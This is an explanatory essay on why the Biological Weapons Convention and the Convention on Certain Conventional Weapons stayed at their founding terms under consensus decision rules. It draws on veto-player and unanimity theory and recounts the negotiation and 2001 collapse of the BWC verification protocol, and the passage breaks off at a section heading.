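# Technology treaties that stayed at their founding terms under consensus rules

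## What is a consensus rule, and what counts as strengthening a treaty?

Two arms-control treaties have stayed close to their original obligations, although most of their members have wanted to add to them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which a United Nations conference adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states attach separate agreements on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Talks on a system for checking compliance with the BWC collapsed in 2001. CCW talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) began after a 2013 decision, but in November 2026 participants still had no authority to negotiate a treaty.

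Meetings under both treaties decide by consensus, which means a decision passes if no participating state formally objects. Any one of these states can therefore block a change, which may explain why the treaties have stayed the same. But a state with strong reasons to refuse might have refused, or stayed outside, under any rule, and the two explanations call for different remedies. The choice of rule also matters for proposed international red lines on AI, which would prohibit specified AI behaviours or uses, because states would need a forum and a procedure for adopting them.

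A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it, called its parties (or High Contracting Parties in the CCW). A protocol is a separate binding agreement attached to an existing treaty. Parties meet at review conferences, usually every five years, to assess how the treaty is working and decide on further work. They often give that work to a smaller or longer-running group, whose mandate is the agreed instruction on what it may produce and by when. A group with a mandate to "consider" a subject can meet for ten years without authority to negotiate a treaty on it.

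### What one objector can do

| Decision rule | What a decision needs | What a single objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes cast | Vote no and lose |
| Qualified majority | A larger fixed share, often two-thirds | Vote no and lose, unless enough others join it to make up a blocking minority |
| Consensus | No formal objection | Stop the decision by objecting |
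| Unanimity | A positive vote from every state | Stop the decision by voting no, or by withholding a yes |

Consensus usually means the absence of any formal objection, a definition from the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two officials of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), add in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that a request for a vote counts as an objection. Consensus requires less of a reluctant state than unanimity does, because the state only has to stay silent. It can let a text through and then put its reservations on the record, or "dissociate" itself from particular passages. The United States did so in July 2025, when it allowed a UN working group on information security to adopt its final report and then dissociated itself from passages in four paragraphs, over references to gender and to the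 UN's development goals. But a state has nearly the same power to block a decision under either rule.

Silence also makes the record of a consensus body hard to interpret. When one delegation objects, others that share its view need not speak, and Ebo and Prizeman note that states can "hide behind" the one that breaks consensus. A lone objection on the record therefore shows only that at least one state was opposed. A recorded vote would give a better count, and the lack of one is one reason it is hard to separate the effect of the rule from the interests of the states working under it.

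As treaty negotiators normally use them, the four rules govern how a text is adopted, not who must obey it. A new treaty or protocol binds only the states that later ratify or otherwise accept it, so a state may join the consensus on a text and never become a party. Negotiators could have adopted a text by vote over a holdout's objection, but the vote could not have forced the holdout to admit inspectors to its laboratories.

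### What the two treaties provide

The BWC has two articles on change, and neither requires consensus. Under Article XI, any party may propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of the parties have accepted it, but only for the parties that accept it. The UN's summary of the article, on UNODA's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, omits this last condition. The article sets no procedure for agreeing on an amendment's wording.

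Article XII provides for a review conference five years after entry into force, or earlier if a majority of parties ask for one. The same UNODA page describes a review "every five years", but the treaty text mentions only one conference. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) explains that the five-year cycle developed through practice and later decisions. The Seventh Review Conference in 2011 decided that conferences should be held at least every five years. An objector in the BWC can threaten existing arrangements as well as new proposals, because some arrangements continue only if the conference agrees to keep them. For example, the treaty's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, would cease to exist if the parties did not agree to renew its mandate.

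The decision rule itself sits lower down, in the conference's rules of procedure. Rule 28 of the *Rules of Procedure of the Conference* gives questions of procedure to a simple majority of those present and voting. For questions of substance it works in stages:

1. Delegates make every effort to reach consensus, and should not vote until those efforts are exhausted.
2. If a matter nonetheless comes to a vote, the president of the conference defers it for 48 hours and uses the time to seek general agreement.
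3. If that fails, the conference votes. A proposal passes with two-thirds of the states present and voting, provided that these also make up a majority of all the states taking part.

On paper, no single state has a veto at a BWC review conference. A proposal on a matter of substance needs yes votes from two-thirds of the states voting and from a majority of those attending. Abstentions do not count as votes. If 120 states attend and 30 abstain, two-thirds of the remaining 90 is 60, but a majority of 120 is 61, so the proposal needs 61 votes and would pass over 29 opponents. If delegates dispute whether a question is one of procedure or of substance, the president rules on it, and a simple majority can overturn the ruling.

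In practice every state has a veto, because the parties have never used the voting rule, partly for reasons of timing. Revill and colleagues point out that a president can hardly declare all efforts to reach agreement exhausted before the last day, and by then the 48-hour delay before a vote runs past the end of the conference. The diplomats and experts they interviewed mostly advised against voting, since it could backfire and split the membership. Richard Guthrie raised the possibility of a vote in CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024), a report on a BWC meeting. He attributed the reluctance to self-interest, because most states would not want to be in the minority on a later question.

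States avoid voting in other arms-control forums too. The BWC's rules came from those of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose review conferences have never voted on a substantive outcome either. According to Ebo and Prizeman, the prevailing view there is that an outcome without consensus would be politically weak. Meetings on the UN's small-arms programme also had a voting rule that states left unused for years, but a dispute over ammunition in 2018 led them to vote. They later went back to consensus.

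Groups working under the BWC have differed in whether their written rules require consensus. The rules for negotiating the verification protocol in the 1990s required all 56 participating countries to agree, according to Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*. The working group on strengthening the treaty, which began meeting in 2023, adopted the rules of procedure of the Ninth Review Conference, according to its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). It nevertheless operates by consensus, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In August 2026 its members were still arguing about the role of consensus in the new activities they hoped to set up.

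The CCW, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), is different. Article 8 allows any party to propose an amendment, or a new protocol on a category of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, the treaty's official keeper, then asks the parties whether to hold a conference. If a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees, the conference must meet, so one objector cannot prevent it.

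Under Article 8 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a conference may agree on new protocols, but these "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The treaty never uses the word "consensus", but the phrase refers to the 1980 conference, and the parties have treated it as requiring consensus. The campaign group Human Rights Watch notes in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) that a single country can therefore block a proposal. Article 8 also invites states outside the treaty, as well as its parties, to participate fully in a conference on a new protocol, so there are more potential objectors than CCW members.

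The conference rules do not soften this. In the CCW Review Conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the rule on decisions is a single sentence that refers back to Article 8, with no provision for a 48-hour delay or a two-thirds vote. The drafters seem to have avoided the language of voting altogether. For example, the CCW draft puts a motion to close a debate "to the Conference for decision", while the BWC rules put it "to the vote".

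One level further down, the mandate of the expert group on autonomous weapons explicitly requires the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus" (reproduced in CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2025). A state that wanted the group to vote would first need consensus among the parties to change the mandate.

The CCW also decides procedural matters by consensus. In November 2024, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if the parties restricted observers' participation. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that the parties met informally instead. Under the BWC's written rules, a simple majority could settle such a procedural dispute.

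The CCW veto is odd because a new protocol could impose so little on an unwilling state. A country joining the treaty has to accept only two of its protocols. A new one comes into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that consent. A government that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could stay out and let the others adopt it, but by objecting, it prevents them from having the protocol within the CCW.

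### Four kinds of strengthening

Strengthening a treaty means adding or tightening obligations, or adding ways to check that states keep them. The mildest way is a shared interpretation, in which the parties agree on what the existing text means without changing it. For example, Article I of the BWC does not expressly forbid the use of biological weapons, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that the 1996 review conference reaffirmed in its Final Declaration that use is still a violation. BWC parties record such agreements as "additional understandings".

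A political commitment goes further, because states promise to do something new, but it creates no legal duty. The BWC's confidence-building measures are the standard example. Review conferences have asked parties to exchange information under them, but a party that sends nothing has not broken the treaty.

A binding obligation needs an amendment or a protocol, which each state then accepts under its own procedures. It differs from a political commitment in legal force, though the content can be the same. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, report an American proposal to consider turning confidence-building measures into annual, legally binding declarations. States might declare much the same information as before, but withholding it would become a breach. The CCW has gained binding rules several times since 1980. One of them, a 1995 protocol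 on blinding lasers, appears in the International Committee of the Red Cross's guide, *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*.

Verification lets parties find out whether the others comply. As Tucker describes it, the draft BWC protocol of 2001 combined mandatory declarations of relevant facilities, routine visits to them, and short-notice investigations where a party suspected a violation. Verification overlaps with the other categories, since a government can invite visitors voluntarily, but a right to inspect a site against its government's wishes requires a binding obligation.

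States disagree about which of these are worth having. In the BWC working group, Littlewood and Lentzos found that Iran regarded anything short of a legally binding agreement as insufficient. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union opposed making a single binding instrument the only way forward, but they did not reject every binding measure. Iran would therefore look like the holdout if states proposed a package of voluntary steps, and the United States would if they proposed a full verification treaty.

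The two main cases lacked different things. The BWC already had a complete ban, shared interpretations of it and some political commitments, but it lacked verification and the binding obligation needed to establish it. Verification matters because the ban depends on purpose. A pathogen that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory is unlawful in a weapons programme, and the treaty gives outsiders no formal way to find out which they are dealing with. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, a remedy Tucker calls ineffective.

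The CCW had no specific rule on autonomous weapons to verify. The general international law on armed conflict applies to them as it does to other weapons. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the expert group has been divided from the start over whether that law is clear enough or states need new rules. States therefore failed to add a rule to a treaty designed to take additions. "Founding terms" has a narrower meaning for the CCW than for the BWC, because the CCW as a whole has grown but has no more specific law on autonomous weapons than it had in 1980.

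Efforts to strengthen the two treaties were also blocked at different stages. BWC parties agreed in 1994 to negotiate a binding protocol, and the decisive objection came in 2001, when they already had a 210-page draft from their chairman. CCW parties had not agreed even to start negotiating a binding protocol by November 2026.

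## Why does a rule of unanimous agreement keep the first terms in place?

When every member of a group can block a change, the group keeps its existing terms unless someone finds a proposal that no member likes less than those terms. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly with towns, fisheries and the European Community in mind. They usually write about unanimity, but most of their reasoning also applies to consensus.

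### Five states on one scale

Suppose five states belong to a treaty whose strictness can range from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a total ban with full inspection). The founding terms are set at 3. Each state has a preferred level and likes an outcome less the further it is from that level. If the states cannot all agree on a change, the treaty stays at 3.

| State | Preferred level | Levels it likes better than 3 | Effect on it of a move from 3 to 5 |
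|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Anything below 3 | Loses 2 |
| B | 4 | Between 3 and 5 | No change |
| C | 6 | Between 3 and 9 | Gains 2 |
| D | 7 | Anything above 3 | Gains 2 |
| E | 9 | Anything above 3 | Gains 2 |

Under unanimity the level cannot move from 3, because A already finds it too strict and objects to any increase, while the other four object to any decrease. Under majority rule the result is 6, the middle preference of the five, because A, B and C prefer 6 to anything stricter, and C, D and E prefer it to anything weaker. A two-thirds rule, like the one BWC members have never used, would require four of the five votes, including B's, so the level could rise only to just under 5.

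If A, the most reluctant of the five states, left the treaty, the other four could unanimously agree to raise the level from 3 to just under 5. They would stop there because B prefers 4, so 5 would be no better for it than 3. The treaty can therefore move once the most reluctant state leaves, but only as far as the next most reluctant state allows.

In a 1980 book on the management of North-East Atlantic fisheries, Arild Underdal argued that when a measure needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they judge it only on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to ...". This is his "law of the least ambitious program". According to Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), he assumed that states weigh the consequences of each option and care only about their own gains. Underdal accepted that arguments, payments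 or pressure can sometimes change a reluctant state's position. In 1998 he added that only "pivotal" parties, the ones the others cannot do without, have a veto in practice. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it.

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) develops a broader theory to compare national governments. A veto player is any person or body that must agree before a change can happen, and the "winset" is the set of outcomes that all the veto players prefer to the status quo. In the example, the winset is empty while A is a member and runs from 3 to 5 without A. The winset tends to shrink when there are more veto players or larger distances between their positions.

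Counting the veto players can mislead, however, because a player whose preferences lie among those of the others adds no further obstacle to change. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule. Suppose a sixth state joins and prefers a level of 2. Nothing changes, since A already blocks every increase that the newcomer would block. But if A then leaves or gives way, the newcomer keeps the treaty at 3. An observer who had heard only A object would wrongly expect its departure to let the others raise the level. This is the problem noted earlier of states that hide behind the one that breaks consensus.

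Tsebelis also considers who makes the proposals. If A is absent and B makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, B will propose 4. If E makes the offer instead, it will propose a level just under 5. If A is present, no change can win unanimous agreement (the winset is empty), so it makes no difference who drafts the text. A skilful chair can help states find an acceptable outcome when one exists, but cannot create one by drafting alone.

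### When the terms wear out

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) asked why the European Community and West Germany's federal system kept policies that worked badly. In both systems, central decisions needed the unanimous or nearly unanimous consent of the member governments. He argued that the outcome depends largely on the "default condition", meaning what happens if the governments fail to agree. Before a joint policy exists, each government remains free to act alone, so it will join only on terms that suit it. Once the policy exists, failure to agree leaves it in force, and a single government that still likes it can block changes to it even as circumstances change.

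Technology is one such circumstance. Suppose the treaty's text stays the same, but new methods allow states to do much of what it was meant to prevent, and its real strictness falls from 3 to 0.5. A, which prefers 1, now wants a stricter treaty too. But it will accept a revision only up to 1.5, which is as far from its preference as 0.5 is, so the others can restore the treaty to at most half its original strictness. If strictness had fallen only to 2, A would have blocked any repair and kept a weaker treaty that the other four would never have agreed to.

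Scharpf's main European case was the Common Agricultural Policy, under which the Community bought farm produce at guaranteed high prices. Farmers produced growing surpluses, and the subsidies rose from about 6 billion European currency units in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Governments made some changes in 1984, but only when Britain threatened to leave and the policy was close to bankruptcy. Holdouts can thus agree to modest changes when a policy is failing, but they do so late.

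The default can also work against the founding terms. If the five-state treaty expired unless its members renewed it, the level would fall to 0 if they failed to agree. A would prefer that to renewal at 3, and would agree to renew only at a level of 2 or below. The BWC's secretariat also lapses unless members renew it, but the ban has no expiry date, so an objector cannot end it by refusing to renew.

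The "trap" in Scharpf's title also applies to the decision rule. Governments that want to replace unanimity with majority voting need unanimous agreement to do it, and each has reason to value its own veto. He observed that governments sceptical of European integration would be more willing to compromise on policy than to give up control over later decisions. He found that in Germany unanimity could develop even where no formal rule required it.

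Environmental agreements show a similar gap between written rules and practice. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from Breitmeier, Young and Zürn's database. Unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of the rules in actual use. Qualified majorities made up 22% of the formal rules and 8% of those in use. The BWC members' reluctance to vote is therefore common among states.

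One part of Scharpf's argument fits the BWC and the CCW poorly. Members of the European Community had given up much of their freedom to act alone in the fields they regulated together, so a deadlock could leave them with no effective policy at any level. Parties to the two weapons treaties can still adopt stricter rules at home or negotiate a separate treaty. Scharpf excluded from his theory groups that members can leave very easily.

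### Buying a holdout's consent

Compensation could win A's agreement to a change. With the original terms at 3, a move to 5 loses A 2 units and gains C, D and E 6 in total, while B neither gains nor loses. If C, D and E could transfer some of their gain through money, trade access or a security guarantee, any transfer to A of more than 2 units and less than 6 would leave all four better off, and B would need only a token amount.

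Payments between states could in principle take the treaty further, to 6, where A loses 3 and B loses 1 but C, D and E gain 9 in total. The net gain of 5 is the largest available on this scale. If states could bargain without effort or expense and all kept their promises, unanimity would lead to the same level as majority rule, but C, D and E would have to compensate A and B instead of outvoting them.

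In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock put this argument in general form by asking what decision rule a rational person would choose before knowing which side of later disputes they would be on. Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* gives the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. If the smoke does more harm than it would cost to remove, the neighbours can pay the owners to remove it, and everyone gains. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that if no such payment could win everyone's consent, the change was not worth making. This conclusion holds only if reaching the agreement takes no time, effort or money.

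Buchanan and Tullock divide the costs of any collective arrangement into two kinds. External costs are those that other people's decisions impose on a person. Decision-making costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they plot both against the number of people who must agree. As that number rises, external costs fall to zero at unanimity, while decision-making costs increase, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two, and it varies with the subject.

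The steep rise comes from what economists call hold-up. If a proposal needs only a majority and one member asks too much for its vote, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity they need every vote, so each member can try to take the whole benefit of the agreement for itself. In the example, A needs a little over 2 units to accept a level of 5, but it can demand almost 6. B can also demand a payment, although it loses nothing from the change. If A asks for 4 and B for 3, their demands exceed the 6 units available and the deal fails. C, D and E also have reason to understate their gains so that the others pay more.

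A rule slightly weaker than unanimity can considerably reduce the problem of holdouts. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock describe American towns where a landowner could depart from the zoning rules unless 20% of the nearby owners protested. A stubborn neighbour who might have held out for an enormous sum under unanimity had reason to take a moderate offer, because he could not be sure enough others would join his protest. Buchanan and Tullock also expected the costs of agreement to rise with the size of the group. In the Biological Weapons Convention protocol talks, 56 countries each had a veto.

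Buchanan and Tullock were not quite consistent about the effects of hold-up. In one chapter they thought unanimous agreement in a large group "almost impossible". In another they argued that rational members would eventually reach an efficient agreement, after wasting a good deal of effort, because the gains from a deal remain available until the members make one. On the second view, hold-up explains long, wasteful negotiations better than it explains a treaty that stays the same for fifty years.

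States can also compensate each other with concessions on another subject, which is known as issue linkage. Suppose the treaty has a second scale, for technical assistance, that also stands at 3, and that each state adds up its distances from its preferred positions on the two scales. A wants assistance at 8 and the others want it at 4. A package with strictness at 4 and assistance at 5 leaves A 1 unit further from its preferred strictness but 2 units closer to its preferred assistance. Each of the others ends up 1 unit closer on strictness and no further away on assistance, so all five should accept the package.

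But if the others preferred to leave assistance at 3, each of them would lose 2 units and gain only 1 from the same package, and they would refuse it. Linking issues also gives members a reason to withhold consent from a measure they like until they get something they want on another issue, as some states did in the BWC talks when they tied verification to trade in biological technology. Scharpf thought this likely wherever governments distrust how a group shares its burdens and benefits, since they will use their veto on policy to improve their share.

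Some losses are also hard to compensate. Scharpf names losses that nobody can quantify, such as a loss of sovereignty, and losses of uncertain size or timing. Arms control can involve both. A government that admits inspectors to a military laboratory cannot easily say what its secrets are worth or how likely it is to lose them.

Finally, the parties have to trust each other to keep their side of the deal. Caro-Burnett's *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* points out that a transfer between countries must be self-enforcing, meaning each country must find it worthwhile to go through with it. If C, D and E pay A at once, A can take the money and later ignore the new terms. If they pay in yearly instalments, A has to rely on governments not yet in office. The factory and its neighbours could enforce a contract in court, but states seldom have a court that can compel payment.

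Tsebelis accepted that payments of this kind were possible but left them out of his theory, because once they are allowed, almost any outcome becomes acceptable to everyone and the theory predicts very little. Explanations of a particular treaty call for the same caution, since it is very hard to show after a failure that the right offer would have won the holdout over.

### The case for keeping the veto

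Buchanan and Tullock regarded unanimity as the ideal rule and majority voting as one of several practical compromises made because agreement is hard to reach. Only unanimity ensures that no member suffers from a decision it opposed. In the example, if a majority voted for 6, A would lose 3 units and B would lose 1, and neither would receive anything in return. Where a collective decision could severely harm a member, Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on something close to unanimity and accept the delay. A limit on weapons that a government thinks it may need for its defence is plausibly such a decision.

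Buchanan and Tullock argued that groups whose members differ sharply need the most time and effort to agree, so a rule near unanimity burdens them most. Yet their members will refuse any other rule, because they have the most to fear from one another's decisions. The two concluded that such groups should decide fewer things collectively. That advice does little for states that want a common limit on a weapon because they distrust one another.

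A veto also protects terms that states have already agreed. In the example, it stops A from lowering the treaty to 1. Hovi and Sprinz describe the UN sanctions on Iraq after its 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the sanctions, and once they were in place, any permanent member could block their removal. In 1996 and 1997, the United Kingdom proposed to limit the effect of some rulings of the European Court of Justice, but failed because a treaty change needed unanimous support. Unanimity therefore favours whatever terms exist, strict or weak. Underdal's law fits cases in which keeping the existing terms is the least ambitious proposal. It fails when a member proposes to weaken them, as the United Kingdom did, and the others refuse.

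*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes a widely held view, based on the theory Tsebelis pioneered, that countries with more veto players can commit to a policy more firmly but are less able to adapt it.

In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) give another argument for unanimity, based on the fact that nobody can force a sovereign country to comply with a collective decision. A voting rule therefore works only if the countries that lose a vote still find it worthwhile to comply. If the five states voted for 6, complying would leave A five units from its preferred level. A would comply only if it expected to lose more than that when the others stopped cooperating with it. Under unanimity a state faces this choice less often, because it can block the decisions it would want to ignore. In an earlier version of the paper, Maggi and Morelli (2003)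 found unanimity to be the best system "for a wide range of parameters".

Their result depends partly on whether the members are alike. Caro-Burnett notes that when they are, the model can explain only unanimity or a supermajority as the best rule. In Caro-Burnett's own model, where members differ, the best arrangement often gives votes to only some countries.

Maggi and Morelli's argument also supports the consensus practice of the BWC and the CCW less than it first seems to. It concerns decisions that members are expected to carry out, but a protocol binds only the states that join it, so a state that opposed one could stay out and would have nothing to disobey.

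A better reason to give A a veto is that the others may need its participation. If C wants stricter terms mainly because it fears A's weapons, a protocol without A does little for C, and C may lose little by waiting for A. If C also values a shared standard among willing states, or expects that standard to put pressure on A later, the veto deprives C of something useful. Treaties that states have made without the major powers provide some evidence on this.

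Some rules also lie between a full veto and a vote. A World Economic Forum article (2015) reported strong support for unanimity with "constructive abstention", which lets a member stand aside without blocking the rest. Consensus already gives states much the same option, since they can stay silent. This option helps when a state is lukewarm about a proposal, but state A would rather block an increase than stand aside.

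### Where the model is too simple

The example assumes that preferences are fixed and that a state loses nothing by objecting. In practice, a state that blocks the others may lose goodwill or cooperation elsewhere. Hovi and Sprinz describe how European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants under unanimity in the 1980s, with the United Kingdom as the least ambitious. The others compensated its former allies until it stood alone, and it then made concessions. The British government may have conceded without changing its view of the limits, only because continued resistance had become too damaging. In the five-state example, A would let a level of 5 pass if the goodwill or cooperation it lost by objecting were worth more than 2 units.

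Isolation may work less well when several governments are reluctant. When the same governments negotiated over catalytic converters for small cars in the late 1980s, several were reluctant, and the talks stalled. Agreement became possible when the decision rule changed to majority voting, though Hovi and Sprinz say other factors contributed. Two cases from one unusually close-knit organisation are thin evidence, but they suggest that a holdout is much harder to persuade when others share its position.

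Preferences can also depend on how members approach a negotiation. Scharpf contrasts bargaining, in which each government pursues its own interest, with "problem solving", in which governments pursue a common goal and accept some losses for it. He thought a shared sense of vulnerability could encourage problem solving, but that governments easily slip back into bargaining. Rival military powers may feel vulnerable mainly to each other, which makes problem solving harder to sustain.

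The order of proposals can also matter. Suppose the states in the eroded treaty at 0.5 consider two revisions, to 1 and to 1.4, and all five prefer either revision to no change. If they consider 1.4 first, A can safely object because it knows the others will then accept 1. If they consider 1 first, one of the others can object, knowing A will then accept 1.4. Hovi and Sprinz show with a similar example that the more ambitious proposal can win under unanimity if it comes last.

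The most doubtful simplification is that proposals can be ranked by ambition on a single scale, as Underdal's law requires. Hovi and Sprinz acknowledge that this ranking can be very difficult when one proposal covers more subjects and another sets stricter rules. The BWC has this problem, since either Iran or the United States can look less ambitious, depending on the proposal.

The predicted outcome of 6 under majority voting depends heavily on the assumption of a single scale, because, as Tsebelis explains, majority voting rarely has a stable result when members disagree about several issues at once. The prediction for unanimity depends less on that assumption, since without payments no rational member will accept an outcome it likes less than the status quo. Extra issues can still reveal a package that every member prefers to the status quo, if the negotiators can find it.

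## What was the biological weapons verification protocol, and how did it collapse in 2001?

The verification protocol was the proposed system of declarations, visits and investigations that BWC members negotiated in Geneva from 1995 to 2001. Many delegations thought they had nearly finished when the United States rejected the text in July 2001.

### How the treaty came to lack verification

The United Kingdom submitted a draft ban on biological weapons to the disarmament committee in Geneva on 10 July 1969. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, told Parliament the same day that it would cover use, production and possession (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*). The draft also banned research aimed at producing the weapons. It had no routine inspections, but a state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate and report to the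 Security Council.

Much of it disappeared in 1971. On 30 March the Soviet Union stopped insisting on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, and it then negotiated a text with the United States alone. Sims (2001) argues in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted almost any agreement, quickly, to clear the way for a nuclear arms deal with Moscow. The identical drafts the two governments presented on 5 August left out the explicit ban on use, all mention of research, and the Secretary-General's role. At first no other Western state would co-sponsor the American draft. Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom did so seven weeks later, after some improvements.

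Article VI of the BWC left complaints to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an inquiry into itself or an ally. A draft Council resolution would have declared the Council ready to consider complaints immediately and take all necessary measures to investigate them, but it would not have removed the veto. In the UN General Assembly, Sweden's Alva Myrdal led an attempt to add a fact-finding stage that no permanent member could block. The Assembly decides by majority vote, and it had recently shown some independence by adding wording to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and sending a treaty on seabed weapons back to Geneva in 1969. This time the sponsors withdrew all their amendments, and the Assembly commended the text unchanged on 16 December 1971. The superpowers got the treaty they wanted from a body in which neither had a veto, so the consensus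 rule cannot explain why the BWC began without verification.

The first serious test came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and infected local people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States found this implausible because defectors had described the inhaled form of the disease. By 1981 it had raised the matter with Moscow three times under Article V, which commits parties to consult one another, and had received the same answer each time. As Sims points out, BWC members had agreed in 1980 that a party could call a consultative meeting open to all of them. The United States never called one over Sverdlovsk, and no party called one until 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading an insect pest.

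The scale of the Soviet programme became known later. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 Russia acknowledged that offensive work had continued after the treaty took effect. Tucker writes that the number of countries that held or were seeking biological weapons grew from five to about a dozen in the treaty's first 25 years, and that some of these countries were members of the treaty.

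### From an expert study to a chairman's text

By 1991 UN inspectors were monitoring Iraq's biological industry under terms the Security Council had imposed after the Gulf War. At that year's BWC review conference, the American delegation insisted that this was the "punitive treatment of a defeated aggressor" and had no wider relevance. According to Sims, one of the officials involved was prevented from briefing the delegates. The conference did agree to a study, and a panel of government experts called VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 to judge whether verification was scientifically and technically feasible. According to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the panel concluded that combining declarations with on-site inspections could increase confidence in compliance and deter violations.

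Biology gives reasons for such a cautious finding. A chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent, but a small quantity of a pathogen can matter militarily, and Tucker notes that modern fermenters can grow it from a seed culture in days. Some drug plants can flush their pipes and tanks clean in a few hours. The negotiators therefore aimed lower than those who wrote the nuclear and chemical treaties. They wanted to make cheating more complicated and riskier, but did not promise to catch it.

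A special conference in September 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all BWC parties, to do the drafting. Its decision, part of which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, recognised that "effective verification could reinforce the Convention". But the group's mandate was only to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures", for inclusion "as appropriate" in a legally binding instrument. The European Union had sought a stronger mandate and failed to get it. The group had four subjects to consider:

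- definitions and objective criteria, such as lists of pathogens and threshold quantities, where specific measures needed them;
- existing and improved confidence-building measures, which it might build into the new system;
- a system of measures to promote compliance, drawing on the work of VEREX;
- measures to carry out Article X of the treaty, which promises members cooperation in peaceful biology.

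The last item was part of the bargain. Many developing countries wanted easier access to biotechnology in return for accepting inspections.

The Ad Hoc Group began work in 1995 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador. It had no draft treaty until July 1997, when it moved to a "rolling text", a working draft that delegations revise from session to session, with disputed words in square brackets. The October 1997 version of the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Rolling Text of a Protocol to the Convention* had brackets around some of its headings, including "Definitions" and "Thresholds", and a note that the text implied no agreement on scope or content. Sixteen more versions followed. Any delegation could keep its preferred wording in the draft by refusing to remove the brackets, so successive versions recorded the disputes more precisely without settling them.

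Governments also put very different amounts of work into the protocol. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, counted over 450 working papers. South Africa submitted 78 of them, the United Kingdom 44, Russia 27 and the United States 16. President Clinton had told the UN in 1996 that the negotiating group should finish by 1998.

From July 2000 Tóth consulted delegations privately, circulated possible compromises and revised them. By February 2001 he had covered nearly the whole protocol, and South Africa and the European Union, among others, asked him for a complete draft. He released it on 30 March 2001, with 30 articles, three annexes and nine appendices. The Acronym Institute noted that only seven weeks of scheduled talks remained before the review conference in November, the group's deadline.

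Tóth based his draft on the last rolling text rather than writing a new treaty. In *The Composite Protocol Text* (2001), Pearson, Dando and Sims compared the two article by article and found the language of many articles essentially unchanged. Tóth made his own choices mostly in the passages that had been in brackets. The three scholars openly supported the protocol and call nearly all his compromises reasonable, but their account of the provisions agrees with Seth Brugger's summary for the Arms Control Association.

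### What states would have declared

Each state would have had 180 days from the protocol's entry into force to make two declarations about the past. One covered any offensive programme between 1 January 1946 and the date on which it joined the BWC, and the other covered its defensive work over the previous ten years. After that it would have reported every year, by 30 April, on:

- its biological defence programme, in summary, with details of the larger defence facilities;
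- all maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens;
- high-containment laboratories of more than 100 square metres, if they made vaccines or certain other products or genetically modified any agent on the protocol's list;
- containment facilities for plant pathogens, above the same size;
- other sites that worked with listed agents in particular ways, such as turning them into aerosols;
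- certain plants that produced vaccines, microorganisms or biological pest controls.

The thresholds would have excluded sites of little relevance. Pearson and colleagues give the example of a defence "programme" that consists of one person reading the scientific literature. Defence facilities would also have reported how much biological material they held, but only as a range, such as 10 to 50 grams.

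A state six months late with an annual declaration would have lost access to other states' declarations. The organisation's governing council could then have added penalties, and others would have followed automatically after a year. According to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, the possible penalties included losing the right to sit on the council and the vote in the full conference of members.

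### Visits and clarification

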